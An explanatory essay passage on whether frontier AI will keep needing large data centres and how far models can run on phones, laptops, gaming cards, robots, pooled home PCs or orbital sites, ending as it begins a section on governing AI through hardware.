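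## Will the most capable systems go on needing large installations?

The computing needed for a fixed ability has been falling fast, and a useful system may one day fit on a small device. Frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones at a given date, may still need large installations, because their developers can use every gain in efficiency to make them more capable. Whether they do depends on how much extra computing still improves their ability.

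### What the largest training runs use

Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation from its size and the amount of text it learned from. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model does, so the total is roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3e24 FLOP of training compute. A commenter on *How to Update if Pre-Training is Dead* gives about the same figure and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much.

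OpenAI doesn't publish either input for its models, so figures for them depend on indirect evidence such as spending. There seems to be no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each whole-number generation of GPT used to take around 100 times the computation of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. But it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

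Like GPT-5, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4. If training computation had grown fivefold a year, models at the end of that period would have used over 50 times as much. Some companies trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these didn't clearly beat their rivals.

Epoch AI attributes the dip to a change in how developers train models. They previously used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make reinforcement learning effective at larger scale. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could now match a model that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with $20 million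 of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding.

This kind of saving runs out quickly. By one estimate, developers can scale up this sort of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending that starts at $2 million would reach $20 million after four months and $2 billion after a year, several times the cost of any training run of 2025. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training computation than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but there is no public figure for its training computation, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction.

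### Experiments, reasoning and copies

A model's final training run uses a small part of its developer's computing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure depends on a guess about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over several years. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost a few hundred million dollars, less than a tenth of the 2024 total. Much of the rest presumably went on experiments to plan the final run. So OpenAI's total computing probably rose while its flagship model became cheaper to train.

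Running finished models also takes computing power. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and millions of people use them at once. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI in May 2026.

The largest single site in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's updates, no data centre will be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, after which growth should return to its earlier trend.

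A site of this size could power about 380,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, at the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU that NVIDIA plans for, and reach 1.5e21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At a fifth of that speed, which is typical for training, it would perform 1e27 FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-5, in under six weeks. At full speed, it would match about 1.5 million human brains, using Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s per brain. Running a single copy of any AI system would take far less computing power than this.

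### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Experiments from September 2026 give unusually clear figures for how extra computing affects what a finished model can do. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked out 68 conjectures that he considered both important and hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

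GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. The researchers then let Astra try again, usually with a larger budget and sometimes with a different setup.

| | One attempt each | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per attempt | $300 | varied, generally higher |
| Total spent | roughly $20,000 | over $220,000 |
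| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Spent per conjecture solved | about $10,000 | over $44,000 |

The first total is probably too low. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software tracked spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. The failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each by the time they stopped, which would bring the run to about $37,000. (Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but it actually cost $405 to do so, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.) Epoch AI spent six to eleven times as much in total and got two and a half times as many solutions, so the returns diminished steeply on either figure.

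Spending more helped with some conjectures. Four of the successful attempts cost over $300, the most expensive $1,384, and Astra solved two conjectures in only one of three tries. Spending more made no difference for most of the others. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never solved. If each attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2%.

A single attempt uses a tiny amount of computing power compared with what a data centre can supply. The $218 solution took 15 hours, or about $15 an hour. An H100 costs about 75 cents an hour over five years, counting only its price and electricity, so unless OpenAI sells below cost, the fee could have paid for at most about twenty H100s running at once. The mathematics alone might have needed less, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath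 Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page AI disproof of another Erdős conjecture that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean.

People and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much computing it used for them, so it's hard to tell how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from more computing.

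### Why companies spend what they save

The main reason to expect large installations to last is that more computing helps at any level of efficiency. In the formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted, ability rises with the logarithm of training computation, and better software adds the same amount for everyone who has it. Training with ten times the computation adds about 0.39 points on their scale, roughly what the best models gain in eight or nine months. If two companies have equally good software, the one with ten times the computing stays ahead by that amount, even as the software improves.

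The companies don't always know the same techniques, as Llama 4 Behemoth showed. But techniques spread when secrets leak or researchers change jobs, while a rival's data centre takes years to match. A company that finds a way to train its model for a tenth of the cost therefore has a strong reason to spend the savings on a better model, since its rivals will probably learn the method and do the same. OpenAI's budget seems to fit this pattern.

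Cheaper computing also raises demand. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worth using in more places. Whether this happens with AI depends on how strongly people respond to the price. If the amount they use is proportional to

price^(−ε),

then total spending is proportional to price^(1−ε), and it rises as the price falls whenever ε is above 1. Epoch AI reports that AI is getting 13 times cheaper each year. With an ε of 1.2, a 13-fold fall raises spending by two thirds. With an ε of 0.8, it cuts spending by 40%.

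Nobody seems to have measured ε for AI well. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while prices have fallen steeply. That fits a high ε, but the models also improved over the same period, and companies bought many of the chips to serve customers they hoped to have later.

Customer demand is also more a reason to build many installations than to build one enormous one. People who want cheap answers don't care whether the model runs at one gigawatt site or at fifty smaller ones. Only a training run, or a huge group of copies working closely together, benefits much from having all its chips in one place.

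### Dettmers's case that the hardware has run out

Tim Dettmers is known for compressing language models to run on small machines, so his pessimism about chips is worth taking seriously. In the December 2025 essay mentioned at the start, he argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, since each new idea mostly refines an old one. In AI, exponential improvement in chips offset this growth, so costs rose only slowly, but he thinks that improvement has ended.

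His reason is that useful computing involves moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they do much less to make moving data across a chip more efficient, so memory takes up more and more of the area. A chip with enormous arithmetic capacity would be easy to make but useless, because its memory couldn't supply data fast enough. He says that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features that can be added only once, such as stacked memory, circuits for matrix arithmetic, and numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements in connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, and says scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

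Parts of this argument are sound. Fetching weights already takes far more energy than the arithmetic when a model serves one person, and most of the recent gain in efficiency came from using fewer bits. But the claim that "GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully" is too strong, because Ho and colleagues' formula allows about ten times the efficiency of the H100, even with roadmap values for the wires and voltage.

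Dan Fu replies that companies could get more computing from the chips they already own. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. At xAI, which has around 500,000 GPUs, the share was recently about 11%, according to a person who described an internal memo to The Information. Raising it to 20% would nearly double xAI's useful computing without any new chips. Fu pointed to this unused capacity again when he and Dettmers later debated the issue on FirstMark's podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*

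But this headroom probably won't last long. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, which the largest training runs would use up in one year at their usual rate of growth. Better software also can't recover all of the idle capacity, because the arithmetic circuits spend some of that time waiting for data from memory, as Dettmers himself points out.

A better answer to Dettmers is that AI doesn't depend only on chips. The computing needed for a given ability has been falling at least threefold a year, much faster than chips ever improved. He thinks the transformer is close to the best possible design, but much of the recent gain seems to have come from better training data, which his argument about hardware doesn't address. Progress also hadn't stopped nine months after he wrote, when Astra solved problems that the other four models could not. He had allowed one or two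 years, so this doesn't refute his forecast.

His essay is also an odd argument for the permanence of data centres. He points out that small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach nearly the same ability as the largest American ones with far fewer resources. He expects better software to let people run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own, and he thinks most users will settle for a model that is good enough. If scaling stops paying, he writes, the hardware "becomes a liability and not an asset". (His claim that AGI will never happen is partly about definitions, since he requires it to do physical work as well.)

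### More chips instead of better ones

If chips stop improving, a developer who wants ten times the computing power needs ten times as many chips, ten times the electricity and ten times the floor space. The end of transistor scaling would therefore make the largest installations bigger, as long as someone is willing to pay for them. Ten times the computing power of a site like Colossus 2 would take about 9.5 gigawatts with the same chips, or 4.7 gigawatts with chips twice as efficient.

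Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps rise 100-fold before electricity ran short. If AI computing grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in about five years with no improvement in chips, or about seven if chips kept doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years. Efficiency gains at that rate would delay the limit by only about two years, because AI computing would be growing much faster than chip efficiency.

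The limit on total computing power could rise. Forethought calculates that solar power on Earth could raise total energy use around 3,000-fold, which would allow about 300,000 times as many AI chips as today if AI also used a larger share of that energy. The estimate deliberately ignores human constraints such as cost and regulation, which would limit growth long before the supply of sunlight did.

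A halt in chip progress would, in one respect, make it easier to keep enlarging installations. Companies now replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If new chips were no better, the old ones would be worth running until they broke, and a company could keep adding chips on a constant budget. But its installation would then grow by a fixed amount each year rather than fivefold.

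### Forecasts of a slowdown

The forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that growth in training computation would fall back towards its historical rate unless GPT-5 was good enough to do research. Its reasons were land-use rules, energy supply and construction time. The forecast was partly right, since GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, but the reason was apparently that post-training was a better use of the money.

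Forecasts of a slowdown after about 2028 are mostly based on limits to spending. In one forecast, the computing used for frontier training has been growing about 3.5-fold a year (lower than Epoch AI's figure for the largest runs), mostly because of higher spending. By 2028 a single training system could cost around $140 billion. Few companies could spend much more without enormous new revenue, so growth would drop to the rate at which computing gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. A further 2,000-fold increase would take six years at the old rate and more than 22 at the new one. Another calculation, based on the number of chips that factories can make, gives growth of about 1.55-fold a year, at which the same increase would take 17 years.

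These forecasts assume that AI doesn't earn enough to pay for the next, larger system. If a $140 billion system could do a large share of office work, investors would probably find the money for a bigger one. The forecasts also assume that computing keeps getting cheaper, which is less certain now that the cost of a transistor has nearly stopped falling. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the slowdown would be sharper.

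The supply of chips points to a similar date. The computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, so if the leading companies' computing power grew fivefold a year, their share would double annually. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% in May 2026 and would reach 100% in about two years. They could then give the final training run a larger part of their computing power, but only by leaving less for experiments and customers.

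Epoch AI is more optimistic about the next few years. Its report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that obstacles in computing, power and training data could each probably be overcome until 2030, according to Epoch AI's own summary (2026). That doesn't really conflict with a slowdown in the 2030s, which could easily come a few years earlier or later.

### A method that needs far less

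All these forecasts assume that AI will keep being built the way it is now. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, and he thinks a single gaming GPU might be enough even to train it. If he is right, developers would no longer need to own a gigawatt site to have a frontier system, and the scaling trends would be little help in predicting what comes after.

Owners of the big sites could still use them to run the new method at a larger scale, if it improved with scale, or to run a million copies of it. Epoch AI reports that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. How useful the extra copies would be depends on the work. A million customers could each use their own copy, but 172 attempts at the same few dozen conjectures produced nothing.

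## Where could general-purpose AI physically run?

Frontier systems may continue to fill data centres, but AI of a given ability can run on smaller machines as the computing it needs falls. Which machines can run it depends on their specifications. The table gives one example of each kind of place. Several of the specifications come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI on local machines.

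| Place and example | Memory | Bandwidth | FLOP/s | Power | Largest model at usable speed | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 16 Pro) | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 3.5e13 (8-bit) | a few watts, 12 W at peak | about 4 billion parameters | memory |
| Laptop (Apple M4 Max) | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | about 2e13 (32-bit) | up to about 145 W | 120 billion, with few active | bandwidth |
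| Gaming PC (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1.79 TB/s | 1.05e14 (16-bit) | 575 W | about 30 billion | memory |
| Robot (NVIDIA Jetson Thor) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about 1e15 (4-bit) | 40–130 W | 120 billion for planning, about 10 billion for quick reactions | time |
| Server (eight H200 chips) | 1.1 TB | 38 TB/s | 8e15 (16-bit) | 5.6 kW | about a trillion | memory |
| Data centre (40,000 Rubin chips) | over 11,000 TB | over 300,000 TB/s | 1.6e20 (16-bit) | 100 MW | any existing model | electricity |

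Apple doesn't publish a FLOP/s figure for the M4 Max, so that entry is a third-party estimate. The data centre's memory figures are based on the assumption that a Rubin chip has at least as much memory and bandwidth as its predecessor.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the phone and laptop models themselves. The gaming PC example is Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2026. It needs 24 GB of video memory, according to Notebookcheck's *Meta Muse Glimmer runs offline on one GPU*. For the server, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* confirms that eight H200s can run Mistral Large 3 at 8 bits per parameter. The 610 GB file of its successor, Large 4, would fit in the same memory.

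Dividing a device's memory capacity by its bandwidth gives the time it takes to read the whole memory once. A dense model that filled the memory would have to do this for every token. The RTX 5090 takes 18 milliseconds, so such a model could write up to 56 tokens a second. The M4 Max takes 234 milliseconds, which allows only four. The main limit on model size is therefore memory capacity on the gaming card and speed on the laptop.

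This is why mixture-of-experts models suit laptops but help little on a gaming card. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fills much of the laptop's memory, but the laptop reads only a small part of the model for each token. Newer laptop chips haven't changed the situation much. SpecPicks lists memory bandwidth of about 600 GB/s for Apple's M5 Max and about 256 GB/s for AMD's Ryzen AI Max.

Phones have limited memory and speed. On the iPhone, a 4-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter took 37 seconds to answer a question and drew 9.5 watts, using about 350 joules. A typical phone battery holds about 50,000 joules, enough for about 140 answers. The model got 38% of the questions right, compared with 44.5% on the Mac, partly because the phone needed cruder compression. Osman says that an iPhone can now match GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, but he doesn't name the model or the test.

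Some "AI agents" run on even smaller devices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention one that needs under 10 MB of memory and another that runs on a $5 microcontroller. No useful language model fits in so little memory, so the model itself presumably runs elsewhere.

A class of workstation that fits under a desk now falls between the gaming PC and the server. One Dell model has 748 GB of memory, enough to hold Large 4's compressed file, although much of it is slower memory attached to the main processor.

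### How many questions local models can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and Together AI, studied how much of the work that people now send to data centres could run on local machines. They collected 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and about 38,500 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They tested more than 20 open-weight models on these, most with no more than 20 billion active parameters. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so they used an AI judge to compare each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and counted a win or a tie as correct.

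In the paper's headline result, local models handled 88.7% of the queries, counting a query as handled if any of the models got it right. This way of counting matters a great deal on multiple-choice tests. One of the tests offers ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time. A person at home has to choose a model before seeing which answer is correct, and the best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered about 71% of the queries correctly.

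The paper also contains a lower figure for the combined models. In one of its tables, they solve 98.4% of the chat prompts and 63.0% of the reasoning questions, which averages 80.7%.

Local models have improved quickly. The best one of 2023 answered 23.2% of the queries, and the best of 2024 answered 48.7%. Some of that progress came from more memory, since the 2023 machine had 24 GB and the 2025 machine had 128 GB. On the hardest reasoning questions, the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%.

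The study mainly covers single questions, but a general-purpose AI would have to carry out long tasks. In a small extra experiment, the researchers ran MiniMax-M2.5, a large open-weight model, on the Mac in compressed form and on a server with eight H100s. It completed 37.5% of 80 programming-style tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on the server. On 165 assistant tasks, it completed 14.2% on the Mac and 16.4% on the server. The Mac took about eleven times as long. Running the model locally therefore made it much slower but only slightly reduced the share of tasks it completed, and most of the failures would have happened in a data centre too.

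### How efficient local chips are

"Intelligence per watt" is the share of questions a model answers correctly, divided by the average power it draws. It rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Researchers attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and a factor of 1.7 to better hardware.

They also ran the same models on the M4 Max and on NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip, one question at a time. The B200 delivered 1.4 times as much intelligence per watt. Its intelligence per joule, which also accounts for how long an answer takes, was 1.6 to 2.3 times better. A SambaNova chip was up to 7.4 times better per joule.

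The gap per watt looks doubtful. Dividing the success rates by the published intelligence per watt implies that the Mac's chip drew about 353 watts on all four models in the comparison, and the B200 about 253. The factor of 1.4 is just the ratio of these two numbers. But elsewhere the paper measures the Mac at 240 watts, running a compressed version of the smallest of the four models. It also gives 145 watts as the lowest power among its main test machines. At 145 watts, the Mac would beat the B200 per watt and roughly match it per joule on an 8-billion-parameter model.

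The phone comparison has a similar problem. The paper reports that the iPhone gets about seven times as much intelligence per watt as a workstation, but its accuracy and power figures imply about 22 times. These discrepancies don't affect the accuracy results, and correcting them makes local chips look better than the paper claims.

### Why shared servers use hardware better

The larger advantage of a data centre comes from sharing. Suppose a dense model has N parameters of q bytes each, and a chip with bandwidth B and arithmetic speed F serves b conversations at once. To write the next token in every conversation, the chip needs

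- qN/B seconds to fetch the weights, however many conversations there are
- 2Nb/F seconds for the arithmetic

The two times are equal when b = qF/2B. For NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra with 4-bit weights, this is about 470 conversations. Below that number, an extra conversation adds almost nothing to the time, because the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle. In practice the limit is lower, because each conversation also needs its own KV cache.

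Engineers call this batching, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured its effect on a B200 running an 8-billion-parameter model.

| | One question at a time | 64 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 255 W | 883 W |
| Energy per answer | 6,449 J | 548 J |
| Time each person waits | 25 s | 40 s |
| Answers per hour | 142 | 5,800 |

(The last two rows follow from the first two.) The chip produced 41 times as many answers using 3.5 times the power, but each person waited 15 seconds longer. Energy per answer fell about 12-fold for this model and nearly 20-fold for gpt-oss-120b.

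A laptop with one user rarely has 64 questions to answer at once. Its owner can still get some of the benefit by running several agents in parallel. Osman describes running about 15 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model on eight RTX 3090s at home, though he doesn't say how fast they ran.

Batching also complicates the case for splitting work between homes and data centres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. Software sent the easier queries to four small models on Macs and the rest to Qwen3-235B on data-centre chips that handled 16 at a time. This used 80% less energy than sending every query to the large model if the software always chose the right model, and 64% less if it chose correctly 80% of the time. But the researchers say the saving comes mainly from using smaller models. A data centre could run those same models in large batches, probably using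 even less energy than the Macs.

So saving money is a poor reason to expect AI to move onto people's own devices. Better reasons are privacy, a bad internet connection, or not wanting to depend on a provider. People who already own a device may also not care that a server would use similar hardware more efficiently.

### Brain-scale arithmetic in a phone

Carlsmith's estimate that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain gives a rough target for a handheld device. At the H100's efficiency, that rate takes

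1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 1.4e12 FLOP/J ≈ 700 W.

At the median limit that Ho and colleagues calculate for CMOS chips, it takes

1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 2.9e14 FLOP/J ≈ 3.4 W.

At the ends of their range, chips 50 and 1,000 times as efficient as the H100 would use 14 watts and 0.7 watts. A phone can give off 3.4 watts of heat for hours, but 14 watts would make it too hot to hold. Transistor limits alone would therefore probably not prevent a handheld device from doing arithmetic at a brain-scale rate. However, the roadmap values allow only a tenfold gain over the H100, which would mean using about 70 watts and would require a laptop.

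Memory is a more serious obstacle. At 5 picojoules per bit, one watt is enough to fetch 25 GB a second from DRAM. The power needed depends on how much data the AI has to read as it runs, and Byrnes and Cannell disagree about that amount.

| What the AI reads | Bytes per second | Power for memory |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the iPhone can fetch now | 60 GB | 2.4 W |
| 10 GB of knowledge, ten times a second | 100 GB | 4 W |
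| 100 GB of knowledge, ten times a second | 1 TB | 40 W |
| One byte per operation, at Cannell's 1e14 operations a second | 100 TB | 4,000 W |

A phone could run the systems in the first two rows, though 10 GB is more than the iPhone's total memory. The system in the last row would need a small data-centre rack. If Cannell is right, more efficient arithmetic alone won't make it possible to run a brain-scale AI on a phone.

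Keeping the data on the processor would cut the energy needed to read it to about a hundredth. At the density imec hopes to reach by 2041, 10 GB would take up 2.7 square centimetres of silicon, somewhat more than a phone's main chip today. Storing 100 GB would take up 27 square centimetres, too much for a phone but not for a laptop.

Today's phones already have far more arithmetic capacity than they can use when a model writes for one person. With 4-bit weights, each byte fetched from memory supports about 4 FLOP, so a memory bandwidth of 60 GB a second lets the model use less than 1% of the iPhone's arithmetic capacity. Extra capacity does help a phone read a long document, because the model can process many tokens at once.

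### When Large 4's ability could fit on a gaming card

Mistral Large 4 needs 525 GB at 4 bits per parameter, about 16 times what an RTX 5090 holds. Its actual weights will never fit on the card. But developers may build a smaller model with the same ability, and the time this takes depends on how fast the memory needed for that ability falls. If the need falls by a factor of r each year and card memory grows by a factor of g, the gap closes after

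ln(525/32) / (ln r + ln g) years.

The slower rate below assumes that the memory needed to run a model of given ability falls threefold each year, as the computing needed does. This is an assumption because the threefold figure came from the cost of completing tasks. The faster rate comes from the later version of Xiao and colleagues' study of ability per parameter.

| Yearly fall in memory needed | Card memory stays at 32 GB | Card memory grows 25% a year |
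|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10.8-fold | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| none | never | 12.5 years |

The assumed 25% annual growth in memory is optimistic, since memory grew only about 11% a year between the RTX 3080 and the 5080. But nearly all of the improvement would come from better models anyway. Using Large 4's actual file size of 610 GB and reserving 8 GB of the card's memory for the KV cache raises the estimate from 2.5 years to 2.9.

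Osman makes a similar forecast for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters. He expects an equally capable model to run on an RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk. At 4 bits per parameter, that requires a 12-fold reduction in size, or roughly fivefold a year, which lies between the two rates. He calls this conservative, but he runs a company that helps people run AI locally.

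There is some historical support for the faster rate. Epoch AI lists an outside estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. Google released Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Gemma scored 36% on a set of difficult science questions, against GPT-4's 31%, and people rated the two models' answers about equally highly. That is a 67-fold reduction in parameters in a year, though GPT-4 may have been unusually inefficient, and the two tests cover only part of what GPT-4 could do.

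Several things could break the extrapolation. The clearest is factual knowledge. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that support skills such as reasoning, and those that handle language. He argues that only the last two groups can shrink as methods improve. Suppose the facts take up F gigabytes that never shrink, and the rest falls threefold a year:

memory needed after t years = F + (525 − F) / 3^t.

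If facts account for 5% of Large 4, or 26 GB, the gap takes four years to close instead of two and a half. If they account for 10%, the gap never closes without a card that has more memory, because the facts alone would not fit on this one. Nobody has measured the share. Looking facts up on the PC's disk could avoid much of this problem.

The rate could also change. Xiao and colleagues found that ability per parameter grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT, so the rate seems to depend on how much effort developers put in. It could slow again if developers lost interest in small models. Xiao and colleagues also found that pruning (deleting the less useful parts of a model) and distillation usually produced models with less ability per parameter than the originals. Compressing large models therefore isn't enough, and someone has to keep paying to train better small ones.

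Quantisation does reduce the memory a model needs, but the 525 GB figure already includes much of that gain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter with a 4-billion-parameter one at 16 bits. The larger model took up 7 GB and scored 49.0% on a graduate-level test, while the smaller one took up 8 GB and scored 48.5%. Going below 4 bits might halve the memory needed one more time, but not more than that.

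Large 4 is not a general-purpose AI either. If the first such system needed 5 terabytes of memory, its successor would fit on a 32 GB card after 4.6 years at the threefold annual rate. If the first system needed ten times as much memory, this would take only about two more years. The rate of improvement and the size of the part that can't shrink therefore matter much more than the starting size.

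### The memory shortage

Memory became scarce and expensive in 2026, as manufacturers devoted more of their factories to the high-bandwidth memory that data centres use. This memory uses more silicon per bit than ordinary memory, so shifting production towards it reduces the total supply. Makers of phones, laptops and gaming cards have to compete for what remains.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that lasting price increases could slow the arrival of larger models on local machines. A rise of $5 per gigabyte would add $40 to the cost of a phone with 8 GB, but $640 to that of a laptop with 128 GB. The shortage therefore adds the most to the price of the machines best suited to running large models. Many laptops have their memory soldered in, so their owners can't add more later. Osman says RTX 3090 cards, which came out in 2020, now sell for more than their original price. He gives no figures,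 but scarce memory would help explain the increase, since the card has 24 GB.

The delay may be modest if models keep improving. If the shortage left a typical gaming card with 16 GB of memory instead of 32, a model as capable as Large 4 would run on it about eight months later at the threefold rate, or three and a half months later at the faster rate.

### Robots that need quick responses

A robot can send video to a data centre and wait for instructions, but the wait has a physical minimum. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 km away can't reply in less than 10 milliseconds. Wireless links, network equipment and the model usually add several times that. The total delay is fine for deciding which room to clean, but too long for catching a falling glass or keeping upright on a wet floor. A robot that depended on the network would also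 stop working or fall over when the connection dropped.

The on-board computer has a time limit too. If the robot has to choose a new movement 50 times a second, it has 20 milliseconds for each choice. In that time, the Jetson Thor can read about 5.5 GB from memory, so a dense model at 4 bits can have at most 11 billion parameters. At 200 choices a second, the limit is under 3 billion parameters. A larger memory wouldn't help, because the chip couldn't read it in time.

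A natural solution is to use two models, a small one that controls the body and a large one that plans every few seconds. The large one can run on the robot or in a data centre, since planning can tolerate a delay. Many robots in one building could also share an on-site server and get some of the benefits of batching.

Power is less of a problem in a robot than in a phone. A humanoid robot carries a battery of roughly 2 kilowatt-hours. If the motors used no power, that could run a 130-watt computer for 15 hours, or a 700-watt data-centre chip for under three hours.

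### Computation spread over the internet

People with gaming PCs could also pool them. Seventeen RTX 5090s together have enough memory for the model's 525 GB, with each card holding a few layers. Every token has to pass through all 17 machines in turn. The data for one token is only tens of kilobytes, but if each hop takes 20 milliseconds, the whole trip takes a third of a second. Fetching the weights adds only about 15 milliseconds in total. The group could therefore write about three tokens a second for one person, and could serve many people at once by keeping several tokens in transit.

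Training is much harder to spread out, because the machines have to keep their copies of the weights in sync. In the simplest method, each machine sends out a correction for every parameter after every step. For Large 4, at two bytes per correction, that is 2.1 TB per step. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take about two days to send that much, and training takes many thousands of steps. Some methods let the machines work separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange results, which cuts the traffic accordingly. Each machine, or local group of machines, still needs enough memory to train its own copy, which rules out an ordinary home. Data centres in different cities are better candidates, since they have the memory and faster links.

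Home hardware would also use much more electricity than a data center. Matching the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site would take about 1.5 million RTX 5090s, which would draw nearly 900 megawatts. Home computers connected over the internet are better suited to running many separate copies of an AI, each on its own task, because the copies barely need to communicate.

### Data centres in orbit

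Google and SpaceX, among others, have proposed putting AI data centres in space. In a suitable orbit, solar panels receive sunlight almost continuously, and operators don't have to wait years for a grid connection. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it would need to cover 0.3 square kilometres to supply 100 megawatts.

Cooling is harder than the cold of space suggests, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A satellite can only radiate it. A flat panel at temperature T gives off at most

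2σT⁴ watts per square metre,

counting both sides, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67e-8). At 57 °C, that comes to about 1,350 watts, so 100 megawatts would need 74,000 square metres of radiator, or about ten football pitches. A real radiator would have to be larger, since it also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth. This is possible in principle, but the International Space Station's solar panels supply only about a thousandth as much power.

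The economics of running AI in space depend mostly on weight. On Earth, 100 megawatts of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $440 million over five years. If the chips, panels and radiators for a site of that size in space weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, an optimistic guess, they would total 1,000 tonnes. Launching them would have to cost less than $440 per kilogram to beat the electricity bill, even without counting the price of the panels and radiators. Radiation also damages chips, and technicians can't easily replace the ones that fail.

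A large training run would be especially hard to do in orbit, because the chips need very fast links to each other and would have to sit on one huge structure or on satellites flying close together. Running separate copies of a trained model would be easier, and a low orbit adds only a few milliseconds to each reply.

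## Can AI still be governed through its hardware if it needs little of it?

The smaller the machine that AI can run on, the harder it is for a government to know who has it. Many rules and proposals for controlling AI depend on computing power, because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy and nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. A large training run, by contrast, needs thousands of specialised chips, and a site that holds them is expensive, draws a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that intelligence agencies could probably find any site with the power of 10,000 or more H100s. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced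 processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them.

### Thresholds for training runs and chip clusters

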